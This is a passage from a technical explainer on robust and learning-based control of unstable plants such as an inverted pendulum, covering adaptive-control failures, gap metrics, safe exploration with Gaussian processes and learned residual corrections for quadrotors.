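T·s³ + s² + (k₂ − Tg)s + (k₁ − g) = 0.

The standard test for a cubic (the Routh test) says that all three roots decay if

k₁ > g and k₂ > T·k₁.

The designer meets the first condition by making the cart respond strongly enough to a lean. The second condition limits the lag to k₂/k₁, which is 0.3 s for k₁ = 20 and k₂ = 6. The small-gain condition happens to give the same limit here.

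Suppose a learner then improves the policy on a model without lag. Raising k₁ from 20 to 60 makes the pole lean five times less under a steady push, and the lag-free equations remain stable, so a reward for small angles favours the change. However, the change reduces the tolerated lag to 0.1 s. If the real motor has a lag of 0.15 s, the old gains work, but the new ones make the pole swing about once a second, with each swing twice the size of the last. The simulator does not show this instability because it omits the lag.

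The learner could also raise k₂ to 18, which by the formula restores the 0.3 s limit on T. But that limit comes from an uncertainty set with a single lag, so it does not cover plants with two. If a sensor filter adds a second lag and both are 0.1 s, gains of 20 and 6 still hold the pole up, but gains of 60 and 18 let it fall.

### Plants that look alike until the loop closes

The lag shows that a model can be accurate enough for one controller and useless for another. It helps to have a distance between plants that takes feedback into account. Consider three:

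P₁ = 100/(s + 1), P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²), P₃ = 100/(s − 1).

P₂ is P₁ followed by two lags of 25 ms. After a unit step in the input, both outputs rise to 100 over a few seconds and never differ by more than 5. P₃ is unstable, so its output grows without limit. In recordings of the uncontrolled plants, P₁ and P₂ therefore look very similar, while P₃ looks completely different.

With the simple feedback u = r − y, where r is the target, P₁ and P₃ settle within a few hundredths of a second, at 0.99r and 1.01r, while P₂ oscillates and diverges. The feedback makes the loop fast, so its behaviour depends on how the plant responds around 100 rad/s, where the small lags matter a great deal. The slow behaviour that separates P₁ from P₃ hardly matters, because the feedback overrides it.

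The *gap metric* measures distance in this sense, from 0 to 1. In Glenn Vinnicombe's version, for one input and one output, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

|P₁ − P₂| / ( √(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²) ),

provided that the two plants pass a test that compares their unstable motions. If they fail it, the distance is 1. The square roots discount differences at frequencies where both plants respond strongly. P₁ and P₃ are 0.02 apart, and P₁ and P₂ are 0.89 apart.

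Each pairing of a plant with a controller C has a margin in the same units,

b = the smallest value over ω of |1 + PC| / ( √(1 + |P|²) · √(1 + |C|²) ),

and C stabilises every plant closer to P than b. For P₁ with C = 1, b is 0.71, so the theory guarantees that the controller will work on P₃ and promises nothing for P₂. Both numbers depend on the units of the input and output, so the designer should scale these sensibly first.

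A model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so it may stop being valid when the policy changes. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists this among the reasons adaptive controllers have gone unstable without warning, since adaptation can move the controller outside that range.

### Rohrs's counterexample

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several such designs drive the error to zero even when the plant's parameters are unknown. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper bound on the plant's number of poles and exactly how many more poles than zeros it had. Neglected fast dynamics add poles, which violates that assumption.

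Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what could then happen. (Gunter Stein, of *Respect the Unstable*, was one of the four.) Their plant was

y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u.

The designer models only the first factor. The second adds two poles at −15 ± 2j, a well-damped motion that dies away 15 times as fast as the modelled one. Most engineers would leave it out without a second thought. The controller is u = k_r·r + k_y·y, and it should make y follow the output y_m of a reference model 3/(s + 3). With e = y − y_m, the gains change according to

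k_y' = −e·y and k_r' = −e·r.

In the simulations, the measured output sometimes included a disturbance.

| Target r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems to settle, then goes unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output settles for a long time, then goes unstable |

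At 16.1 rad/s the real loop lags by 180°, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and feed the oscillation. The last row shows a different and more worrying mechanism. With r = 0, the reference output is zero and e equals the measured output m, so k_y' = −m². As long as the disturbance keeps m away from zero, k_y continues to decrease. This is harmless in the first-order model, where a more negative k_y only makes the loop faster, but the real plant goes unstable once k_y falls below −17. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output.

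Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. Their case depends partly on the set-up. Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, notes that different starting gains or a different target frequency can remove the instability, and Rohrs and colleagues agreed that restricting the targets would deal with the first row. But designers cannot choose the disturbances. Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the original explanation incomplete but accept its main point, that the algorithms of the time could not limit the bandwidth of their own loops.

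### The X-15-3

An adaptive controller had already been involved in a fatal crash. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke apart at about 65,000 feet. It was the only one of NASA's three X-15s with the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that kept its gain as high as it could. The MH-96 filtered its own output around 0.5 Hz, where oscillation would first appear. It lowered the gain when the filtered signal passed a threshold and raised it otherwise. Pilots generally rated the MH-96 as good as or better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

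*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 reanalysis by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky of MIT and Boeing, reconstructs the flight from the radio transcript. An electrical disturbance at 85,000 feet degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted in heading, was yawed 15° to the right at its peak of 266,000 feet, and then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began to oscillate and prevented further recovery.

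Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft with a rebuilt MH-96 and assumed that the electrical fault had reduced the effect of the right-hand control surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, paused near 15°, and went into a spinning dive. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) shows sustained oscillations in the gain computer's input that kept it from setting the gain correctly. The simulation did not reproduce the pilot's excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

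The MH-96's rule for changing the gain relied on an unstated model of the aircraft, in which too much gain causes a small oscillation and reducing the gain stops it. That model no longer held when one control surface was nearly useless.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combined linear-quadratic gains at ten flight conditions with an adaptive term, which had bounded parameters and accounted for the limits of the control surfaces. With the same fault, it completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller. That goes too far, because the 80% loss was their own assumption about the fault, and they built the new controller specifically for losses of this kind before testing it on one.

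### Robust modifications

Theorists answered Rohrs mostly by stopping the gains from drifting. *Projection* keeps each gain within limits fixed in advance. The *σ-modification* adds a leak, so that k' = −γ·e·y − σk, where γ is the adaptation rate. The *e-modification* makes the leak proportional to |e|. All three methods require the designer to know something about what the model omits, if only to set the limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, for any target, over a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's.

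Bounded signals can still be far from the target. The leak pulls the gains away from their ideal values even when nothing is wrong, so the modified controllers no longer track the target exactly. In Nguyen's example, the plant is unstable with a growth rate of 1 per second, and with very fast adaptation a delay of 2 ms is enough to destabilise the unmodified controller. Nguyen's own modification tolerates a delay of 280 ms, but the output settles at 1.5 when the target is 1.

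Some fixes were sound in theory but too weak to use. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), the guaranteed gain of a general solution from the 1980s grew so fast with parameter uncertainty that its robustness was negligible. By the small-gain theorem, a loop with a very large gain is guaranteed to tolerate only very small omissions from the model. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) also applies the small-gain theorem, but with a better bound. It proves that the effects of past disturbances on the adaptive loop are proportional to their size and die out exponentially, as in a linear system.

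### L1 adaptive control

*L1 adaptive control* separates estimating an error from acting on it. A predictor runs alongside the plant and a very fast update adjusts an estimate d̂ of the matched disturbance until the two agree. The controller then applies

u = r − C·d̂,

where C is a low-pass filter that removes everything too fast for the actuators and the model. Stability depends on a small-gain condition,

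(gain of H(1 − C)) · L < 1,

where L limits how steeply the unknown disturbance can change with the output, and H depends on the plant, the filter and the desired response. The gain here compares peak values instead of energies, and this *L1 norm* gives the method its name.

In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2010), Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, including Valavani from the original four, repeated Rohrs's experiment on a small unmanned aircraft. They wrapped each adaptive controller around a commercial autopilot and added an artificial second-order filter to the measured turn rate, with a natural frequency of 1.5 rad/s and a damping ratio of 0.45. Leaving out this filter is a harsher omission than Rohrs's because its dynamics fall inside the aircraft's own bandwidth. The lag reached 180° at 1.6 rad/s, and they used that frequency for the target.

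In flight, the conventional adaptive controller's gains drifted and its commands exceeded ±100° per second. When it adapted 1.5 times as fast, the gains blew up after a slow start. In hardware-in-the-loop simulation, the autopilot's internal limits were probably all that had saved the aircraft. The controller with e-modification remained stable but couldn't follow even the constant part of the target. The L1 controller, with a filter bandwidth of 0.6 rad/s, remained stable and followed the constant part but not the oscillation. In another run, the conventional controller was allowed to go unstable. After a switch to L1, the aircraft recovered in about 1.5 s.

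Critics of L1 adaptive control say that the adaptation does very little. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) argues that the method amounts to a fixed proportional-integral controller. *L1-Adaptive Control*, which analyses a simple plant whose state is fully measured, finds that the filter worsens the bounds on performance and robustness, and that very high adaptation rates cause numerical trouble and reduce robustness to unmodelled dynamics. The University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, written by proponents, grants that for a linear plant with known parameters the design follows from a proportional-integral controller with two changes. It attributes the benefit to fast estimation and says that choosing the best filter is an open problem.

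One result from Xargay and colleagues' own simulations supports the critics. With an aileron stuck at −6°, the autopilot alone recovered nearly full performance in about 20 s, compared with 15 s for the L1 controller. The flight test shows convincingly that L1 is more robust than the unmodified adaptive controller, but that is an easy standard to meet, and the test did not include a well-tuned fixed controller with the same filter.

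The autopilot had also already stabilised the aircraft, so a slow filter on the adaptive part did no harm. On an unstable plant, the range of workable filter speeds is narrower, because the filter must be fast enough to correct model errors that would otherwise make the plant diverge, but slow enough to avoid exciting the neglected dynamics.

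## Collecting data without losing control of the plant

Engineers usually model a machine by feeding it varied inputs and recording the response. An unstable plant leaves little time to record. Without control, an error in the 1 m pole grows by a factor of exp(3.13), or about 23, every second. If z starts at 0.01 rad, roughly half a degree, it passes the limit of 0.306 rad after 1.1 s, which gives 55 samples at 50 per second. Starting ten times closer to upright adds only 0.7 s.

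With a controller running, the engineer can record for hours, but the data may be less informative than they look. Suppose the controller a = 20θ + 6θ' balances the pole, so that θ'' = −10.19θ − 6θ'. A different plant, θ'' = 5.81θ − 1.2θ' − 0.8a, with a weaker motor and a slower fall, would move in exactly the same way under this controller. To tell the two apart, the engineer has to add a known signal to the commands. Under a = 2gz, a signal of up to 0.5 m/s² shifts z by up to a sixth of the recoverable range, as much as a motor error of the same size. Exploring therefore reduces the safety margin even when a working controller exists, and sometimes there is no working controller.

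### How much data it takes to find a stabilising controller

Theorists study learning without an initial controller on linear plants, x_next = Ax + Bu + Hw, where w is random noise. The learner applies inputs of limited average size for N steps, then must produce a gain K for which u = Kx stabilises the plant, failing with probability at most δ. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved that N can grow exponentially with the *controllability index* κ, the number of time steps an input needs to influence every state. For a plant with one input, κ equals the number of states, so the bound is most severe for under-actuated plants.

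Their proof uses a chain of n states. The input enters at one end, and each link passes on only a fraction μ of what it receives. The state at the other end keeps its value unless something pushes it, and nobody knows whether the last link pushes it up or down. The two possibilities need gains of opposite sign, so the learner has to find out which is true. By then the input has shrunk by a factor of μⁿ, while noise of size 1 acts on the last state directly. The result is

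N · σ_u² ≥ ½ · (1/μ)^(2κ−2) · ((1−μ)/μ)² · ln(1/(3δ)),

where σ_u² limits the average squared input. With μ = 0.5, δ = 5% and σ_u = 1, the learner needs at least 243 samples for κ = 5, about 249,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved that the growth is never worse than exponential in κ if every link has some minimum strength. The cart and pole together have an index of 4, so this result is no obstacle there.

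The chain is a rather special plant. Its last state doesn't run away by itself, and the noise reaches only that state, which makes the plant hard to identify. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, removed both features. In their chain the last state grows by a factor r > 1 at every step, and noise shakes every state. They compare two plants that differ in one number, the strength with which the input acts directly on the growing state. It is 0 in one plant and

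m = 2 · (2v/(r−1))ⁿ

in the other, where v is the strength of the links and is less than (r−1)/2. A gain that stabilises the first plant can stabilise the second only if the difference is below (2v/(r−1))ⁿ, which is half of m. No single gain therefore works for both. Measuring the number to a fixed accuracy is easy, but the accuracy the learner needs tightens exponentially with n:

N ≥ (σ_w²/2σ_u²) · ((r−1)/(2v))^(2n) · ln(1/(3δ)),

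with σ_w the size of the noise. For r = 2, v = 0.25 and n = 10, the plants differ by 0.002, and with inputs and noise of equal size the learner needs nearly a million samples. An uncontrolled state that doubles at every step would be far out of range after twenty.

Zeng and colleagues also simulated the problem with only that number unknown. The recording length needed for 90% of 200 runs to produce a stabilising controller still grew exponentially with n. Here too, the plants are hard to tell apart until the loop is closed.

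Both theorems concern the worst plant in a family, and basic physics can rule that plant out. For example, knowing which way to move a cart to balance a pole is enough to determine the unknown sign in the 2022 construction, but not to detect a difference of 0.002 in an input coefficient.

### Learning only the part that runs away

Most large plants have few unstable patterns of motion. The pole has one, z, and it still has only one if the model includes a well-damped motor lag and some bending. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, use this to avoid learning the whole of A. If k of the n patterns grow, their algorithm works as follows:

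1. Let the plant run without control until the growing patterns dominate, then record k more states. These states span the growing directions almost exactly.
2. Fit a k × k matrix that describes how the plant moves within those directions.
3. Inject k test inputs, with pauses between them, and measure their effect on the growing patterns.
4. Build a controller that acts once every few steps and cancels the growth accumulated since its last action. The stable patterns die out in between.

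The procedure takes on the order of k log n steps. The state still grows during these steps, but by a factor exponential in roughly k, compared with n for earlier methods. For the pole, half a second without control multiplies z by 4.8 and divides the companion quantity θ − θ'/λ by 4.8, so their ratio changes by a factor of 23. If z starts at 0.01 rad, it grows only to 0.048 rad, and the pole is still easy to recover.

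The proof assumes that there is no noise and that the stable patterns die out fast enough. With one growing pattern, the slowest stable one has to decay faster than the growing one grows. A frictionless pole is at this limit because its two rates are +3.13 and −3.13, and friction at the hinge makes it narrowly satisfy the condition. The cart violates the condition because a coasting cart doesn't slow down. Hu and colleagues think the condition isn't essential.

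Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2025), in *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability*, explain where such conditions come from. Their learner sees only some measurements, not the full state. It excites the plant in separate short runs from rest and estimates how the output responds several steps after an input, when the stable patterns have mostly faded. A low-rank approximation of these responses gives the unstable part F. The learner treats the stable remainder Δ as a model error and designs a controller K by the small-gain theorem. This works if

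‖K/(1 − FK)‖ < 1/‖Δ‖,

with a little room for estimation error. Each norm is the largest response over all frequencies, and the left-hand side is how strongly the controller reacts to a disturbance in its measurement.

For the pole, the smallest left-hand side any controller can achieve is 2g = 19.6 m/s² per radian, with a = 2gz. The unlearned part may therefore add at most 1/19.6 = 0.051 rad to the measured z for each 1 m/s² of cart acceleration. Suppose the pole bends by 0.005 rad per m/s² under steady acceleration, which is well within this limit. With a damping ratio of 2%, the bending is 25 times larger at resonance, or 0.125 rad per m/s², and the guarantee fails.

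Zhang and colleagues call the condition a fundamental limit of splitting the plant in this way, because the small-gain theorem holds in both directions. If no controller meets the condition, then for every controller there is some stable remainder of the permitted size that makes the loop unstable, even if the learner knows F perfectly. The limit applies to a learner who knows only the remainder's size. Zhang and colleagues suggest shrinking the remainder by also learning some of the stable patterns. For the pole, that would mean learning how it bends.

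The number of samples grows as k² and doesn't depend on n. In simulations with five unstable patterns, the method needed fewer and shorter runs than two methods that identify the whole plant. The test was fairly easy because every stable pattern shrank by at least half at each step, and a lightly damped structure would be harder.

### Starting from a weak controller

These methods need a plant that can run uncontrolled for a while or restart after each run, and an aircraft in flight can do neither. The engineer usually has a weak controller that works near the target, and uses it to gather data that justify operating farther away. This requires a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions.

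The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel k(q, q'), the covariance between the values at points q and q'. Here each point is a state and an input, and the function is the residual. The covariance normally falls with distance, so nearby points have similar residuals. Given measurements y with noise σ, the estimate at a new point q and its standard deviation s(q) are

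μ(q) = cᵀ(Γ + σ²I)⁻¹y and s²(q) = k(q, q) − cᵀ(Γ + σ²I)⁻¹c,

where Γ holds the covariances among the measured points and c those between q and the measured points.

Suppose the kernel's length scale is 0.1 rad and one noise-free measurement has been taken at a lean of 0.1 rad. At 0.15 rad, the standard deviation is 47% of its value with no data. At 0.3 rad it is still 99%, so the measurement gives almost no information there.

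The *confidence band* is μ(q) ± β·s(q). Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a standard result that, for one output, sets

β = B + √( ln det(I + Γ/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The band then contains the true function at every point, throughout learning, with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds only if B is a valid upper bound on the function's norm in the space the kernel generates. Roughly, the norm is larger for functions that are larger or change more sharply.

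The learning loop has four steps:

1. Find the largest region {V ≤ c} in which the Lyapunov function V falls for every model inside the band.
2. Among the states and inputs that keep the plant in that region for every such model, go to the one where the band is widest and take a measurement there.
3. Refit the model.
4. Recompute the region, and improve the policy if possible. A narrower band usually certifies a larger region.

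A simpler band illustrates the loop on the pole. The policy is a = 2gz, clipped at 3 m/s², and the motor may deliver less than the command. Data out to |z| = 0.15 rad show a shortfall of at most 0.5 m/s². Beyond that, the designer assumes that this limit rises by at most 10 m/s² per radian. When the command is 3 m/s², z shrinks if z < 0.306 − shortfall/g, which certifies recovery from 0.202 rad. If the 0.5 m/s² limit also holds in new data out to 0.202 rad, the certificate extends to 0.228 rad, and the next round extends it to 0.241 rad. Further rounds approach 0.255 rad but cannot exceed it, because the 0.5 m/s² uncertainty remains.

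*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) estimated the safe region of a simulated pendulum with a fixed controller, starting from a region of 5° and 10° per second. A nominal model with the wrong mass and friction gave a "safe" region that included unsafe states, whereas the learned estimate was conservative. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) also let the policy change. Their nominal model of a pendulum with limited torque underestimated the mass and left out friction. They trained a neural network with two layers of 32 units, and after 50 data points the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one without the pendulum falling.

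The experiment used a weaker guarantee than the theory. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical band too wide for efficient learning and fixed β at 2, so the band holds with high probability for each state separately but not for all states simultaneously. They also check V on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Exploring without resets, and with random disturbances

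Later methods plan whole trajectories. In the algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, every plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under all the models in the band. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the band is wide. If the plant follows that model, the learner takes a measurement at the uncertain state. If the plant deviates, the model was wrong along the way, and the learner can learn from the deviation. The plant never has to restart, and it doesn't have to return to the safe set before the next plan, as long as a safe way back exists.

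The theorem promises that, with probability 1 − δ, the plant never violates a constraint, exploration ends after a finite number of rounds, and the final policy is close to the best that safe exploration can reach. The assumptions are considerable:

- The designer knows the bound B and a bound on the noise.
- The plant starts in a safe set, with a controller that keeps it there under every model in the band.
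- Any state in that set can be reached from any other without leaving it.

If the controlled plant can magnify small differences between states, the bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the planning horizon. This is another reason an unstable plant needs a good starting controller.

In simulations of a drone with aerodynamic disturbances and a racing car, the method's total tracking error was about a tenth of the error of a method that explored first and optimised afterwards. Computing one plan for the car took 32 ms. In that time an error on the pole grows by about 11%, but the fastest sample instability for DIII-D would grow by a factor of several hundred thousand. The method also cannot find safe policies that are separated from the known ones by unsafe ones. Saving the pole by swinging it all the way round is probably such a policy, because a swing that falls slightly short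 drops the pole.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) deals with plants whose random disturbances are unknown and vary with the plant's state. The method assumes smooth dynamics and needs one control known to be safe and one known to bring the plant back to where it can restart, but no nominal model. From repeated runs, it estimates the probability that each control keeps the plant safe and the probability that it allows a restart. Among the controls for which cautious estimates of both probabilities are high enough, it then tries the one whose effects are most uncertain.

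The method's safety level is the lowest probability, over all times in a run, of being safe at that moment. At a level of 90%, fewer than 90% of runs may stay safe throughout, because different runs can fail at different times. In the two-dimensional simulation, the strictest setting allowed a 10% chance of being unsafe at any given moment. The mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities over the whole range of controls was 0.70 under that setting, compared with 0.002 with no safety limit. The estimate falls towards zero far from the data, so the method gives most untried controls a low probability of being safe. For smooth enough plants, the theory requires a number of repeat runs per control that grows with the cube of the number of controls tried. For 1,000 controls, that is on the order of a billion repeat runs per control.

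*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reduces the prior knowledge needed in another way. It starts from a linear model that is good enough to design a stabilising controller, and learns the nonlinear residual with a Gaussian process while the plant runs.

### When the plant is not as smooth as assumed

All the Gaussian-process guarantees depend on a bound B on the unknown function's smoothness, and it is hard to see where an engineer would get one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) examines algorithms that tune a controller on the real machine and use the same kind of band to avoid unsafe settings. It finds that an invalid B easily leads to safety violations, while an overly cautious one can leave the algorithm stuck. Its follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), says that typical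 engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a valid B, and uses a limit on the function's slope instead.

A bound on the slope is easier to reason about than a bound on the norm, but a cautious value still slows exploration. If the designer of the pole's controller assumes 100 m/s² per radian instead of 10, the first round extends the certified range from 0.15 to only 0.159 rad. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates an upper bound on the norm from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The designer no longer has to guess the bound, but the estimate uses data only from states the plant has already visited.

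Exploration can fail when a hidden mode lies at the edge of the explored region. Suppose the cart's motor has a protection circuit, unknown to the control engineer, that cuts the acceleration to 1 m/s² after 0.2 s at full effort. The motor otherwise works as expected. Recovering from 0.202 rad takes 0.12 s at full effort, so the circuit never acts, and the data exactly match those from a motor without it. The loop then certifies 0.228 rad, from which recovery needs 0.22 s at full effort. When the circuit trips, z is still 0.16 rad. With 1 m/s², the motor can recover the pole only below 0.102 rad, so the pole falls.

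Neither more data from inside 0.202 rad nor a better kernel would have helped, because the shortfall jumps from 0 to 2 m/s², which violates the assumed limit on the slope. The shortfall also depends on how long the motor has been working hard, which is not part of the state. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning is impossible without some assumption of this kind about the dynamics, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work. The other premise, a safe initial controller, is easier to check because the engineer can run the controller near upright for a long time, though that test would not have tripped the circuit either.

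Running the motor at full effort for a few seconds on a bench, with no pole attached, would have revealed the circuit and prevented the fall. Suspecting such a cut would also have been enough, because the uncertainty set would then have included a motor that can drop to 1 m/s² at any time, and the loop would have had to stop below 0.102 rad. Without the bench test or the suspicion, the first trip beyond each certified edge tests the smoothness assumption, so the pole should be on a tether.

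## Adding a learned correction to a model-based controller

Data from the first tests show where the nominal model is wrong. The simplest way to use them is to keep the model-based controller and add a learned correction. The correction can be applied to the model, with a network that predicts the model's residual error and a controller that cancels the predicted error or plans with it. It can also be applied to the command, by adding a learned term to the output of a trusted controller.

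### Cancelling a learned residual

Suppose the cart's real acceleration is a + d, where d is the residual, and a network supplies an estimate d̂. The controller subtracts the estimate from its command:

a = g(1 + α/λ)z − d̂,

where α is the decay rate the designer wants. Substituting this into z' = λ(z − (a + d)/g) gives

z' = −αz − (λ/g)(d − d̂).

If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, then |z| grows at a rate of at most −α|z| + (λ/g)ε. This is negative whenever |z| exceeds λε/(gα), so

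|z(t)| ≤ |z(0)| exp(−αt) + (λ/g) · ε/α.

The remaining error is proportional to ε/α. With α = λ, the command is 2gz plus the correction. An uncorrected residual of 0.5 m/s² leaves an error of up to 0.051 rad, and a network accurate to 0.1 m/s² reduces this limit to 0.010 rad, or 0.6°. Doubling α would halve the error, but it would also reduce the longest tolerable delay from 0.19 s to 0.14 s. The main reason to use learning is that it reduces ε without raising the gain.

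The bound has two limitations. First, ε is the largest error anywhere the plant goes, while training usually reports the average error over recorded points, which is smaller. Second, the command must stay within the motor's range. Cancelling a shortfall of 0.5 m/s² uses a sixth of the motor's 3 m/s², so the command reaches the motor's limit at z = 0.127 rad instead of 0.153 rad. The recoverable limit with that shortfall stays at 0.255 rad.

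### When the residual depends on the command

Often the residual depends on the command itself. If the motor delivers a + r(a), the controller has to solve a = a_want − r̂(a), with a on both sides. A digital controller can do this by inserting its previous command on the right:

a_k = a_want − r̂(a_{k−1}).

If the slope of r̂ is at most L in magnitude, an error in one command is multiplied by at most L in the next. For a motor that delivers 70% of what the controller asks for, r̂ = −0.3a, so the error falls to 30% of its previous size at each step and the command settles at 1.43 times a_want. With a slope of 1.2, the error can grow by 20% per step. Even a network trained on data from the 70% motor can have slopes that steep between its data points, so the designer has to limit the slope during training.

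Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, did this for a quadrotor landing in its own downwash, which pushes it up near the ground. Their network predicts the extra force from the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor speeds. *Spectral normalisation* limits its slope: after each training step, they rescale every weight matrix so that its largest singular value stays at a chosen number. The product of these numbers bounds the slope of the whole network, because its activation functions have a slope of at most 1. The iteration converges if

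(largest singular value of B₀⁻¹) · L_a < 1,

where B₀ converts squared motor speeds into thrust and torques and L_a is the network's slope limit.

The error bound then follows from a Lyapunov function. Let p̃ be the position error, s = p̃' + Λp̃ a combined error in velocity and position, m the mass and K the smallest feedback gain on s. With V = ½m|s|²,

V' ≤ −K|s|² + |s| · (L_aρ|s| + ε).

The term L_aρ|s| arises because the network takes the previous command as an input, and the command is assumed to change by at most ρ|s| per update. The error s therefore converges to at most ε/(K − L_aρ), and p̃ to at most that value divided by the smallest entry of Λ. A steeper network has a larger L_a, which lowers the effective gain K − L_aρ even if the network is accurate.

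The assumption about ρ is the weak step. Shi and colleagues support it by arguing that the change in command settles to a small constant, which isn't the same as being proportional to |s|. If the change is instead at most a constant c, the bound becomes (ε + L_a·c)/K, so the conclusion still holds in a slightly different form.

An expert pilot collected the training data by flying the 1.47 kg drone by hand for 350 seconds, down to 5 cm above the ground. Over ten take-offs and landings, the controller had a height error of 13 cm without the network. Adding the network removed this error and reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that crossed the edge of a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm with a network retrained on flights near the table. A version without spectral normalisation sometimes produced commands that crashed the drone.

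### Adapting the correction in flight

A fixed network can't represent wind, because the same state produces different forces in different winds. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the residual force into φ(q, q')·a, where q is the drone's position. The network φ stays the same in all winds, while the 12 coefficients in a vary with the wind. They trained φ on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds up to 6.1 m/s.

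The drone pitches into the wind, so a network could infer the wind from the pitch angle and fit each training wind separately. It would then fail in a new wind. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from φ and penalised φ whenever the prediction was accurate.

In flight, the controller updates its estimate â of the coefficients by

â' = −σâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s,

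where y is the measured residual force, R weights the measurement noise and P is a gain that adjusts itself. The first term is the leak of the σ-modification. The second corrects the force prediction, and the third responds to the tracking error directly. The tracking error converges exponentially to a bound that grows with the network's error, the noise, the leak and the speed at which the wind changes.

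The drone flew six laps of a figure-eight in each wind. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) estimates the missing force from measured acceleration, without a learned model.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
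| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, φ from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The last three columns show results for winds outside the training range. Neural-Fly still had the smallest error there, but its advantage over INDI fell from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 m/s. A version with a constant in place of the network did worse than INDI in the two hardest winds, so the gain depends on the learned φ, not just the update rule.

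### What the input cannot cancel

An under-actuated plant can't cancel every residual, however well the network predicts it. If the input acts through a matrix B with pseudoinverse B⁺, a residual w splits into

w = BB⁺w + (I − BB⁺)w,

and the input can cancel only the first part. Wind on the pole falls partly in the second, and a learned estimate of it tells the controller how far to lean the pole. If the estimate is wrong by ε, the target lean is wrong by ε/g, and the cart stops away from its mark. With gains that make all four patterns of motion decay at 3.13 per second, an error of 0.1 m/s² leaves the cart 8 cm off.

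A quadrotor likewise has to tilt before it can oppose a sideways force. Neural Lander and Neural-Fly both compute the total force needed, including the correction, and rotate the drone so that its thrust points in that direction. The correction is therefore delayed by the time the drone takes to rotate, and O'Connell and colleagues list this delay among the main obstacles to reducing errors to about 1 cm.

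*Safe Trajectory Tracking for Underactuated Vehicles with Partially Unknown Dynamics* (Beckers, Colombo and Hirche) includes the vehicle's turning in the proof. It uses backstepping, which treats the desired force as a command to the attitude and computes the torques that make the attitude follow it. The torques depend on the first and second derivatives of the learned model, so the model must be twice differentiable, which rules out networks with kinks, such as Neural Lander's. The final tracking error is proportional to the model's worst error, with a factor that grows with the model's slope and curvature. The torque formula also divides by the thrust, so it fails at zero thrust, when tilting the vehicle has no effect on its path.

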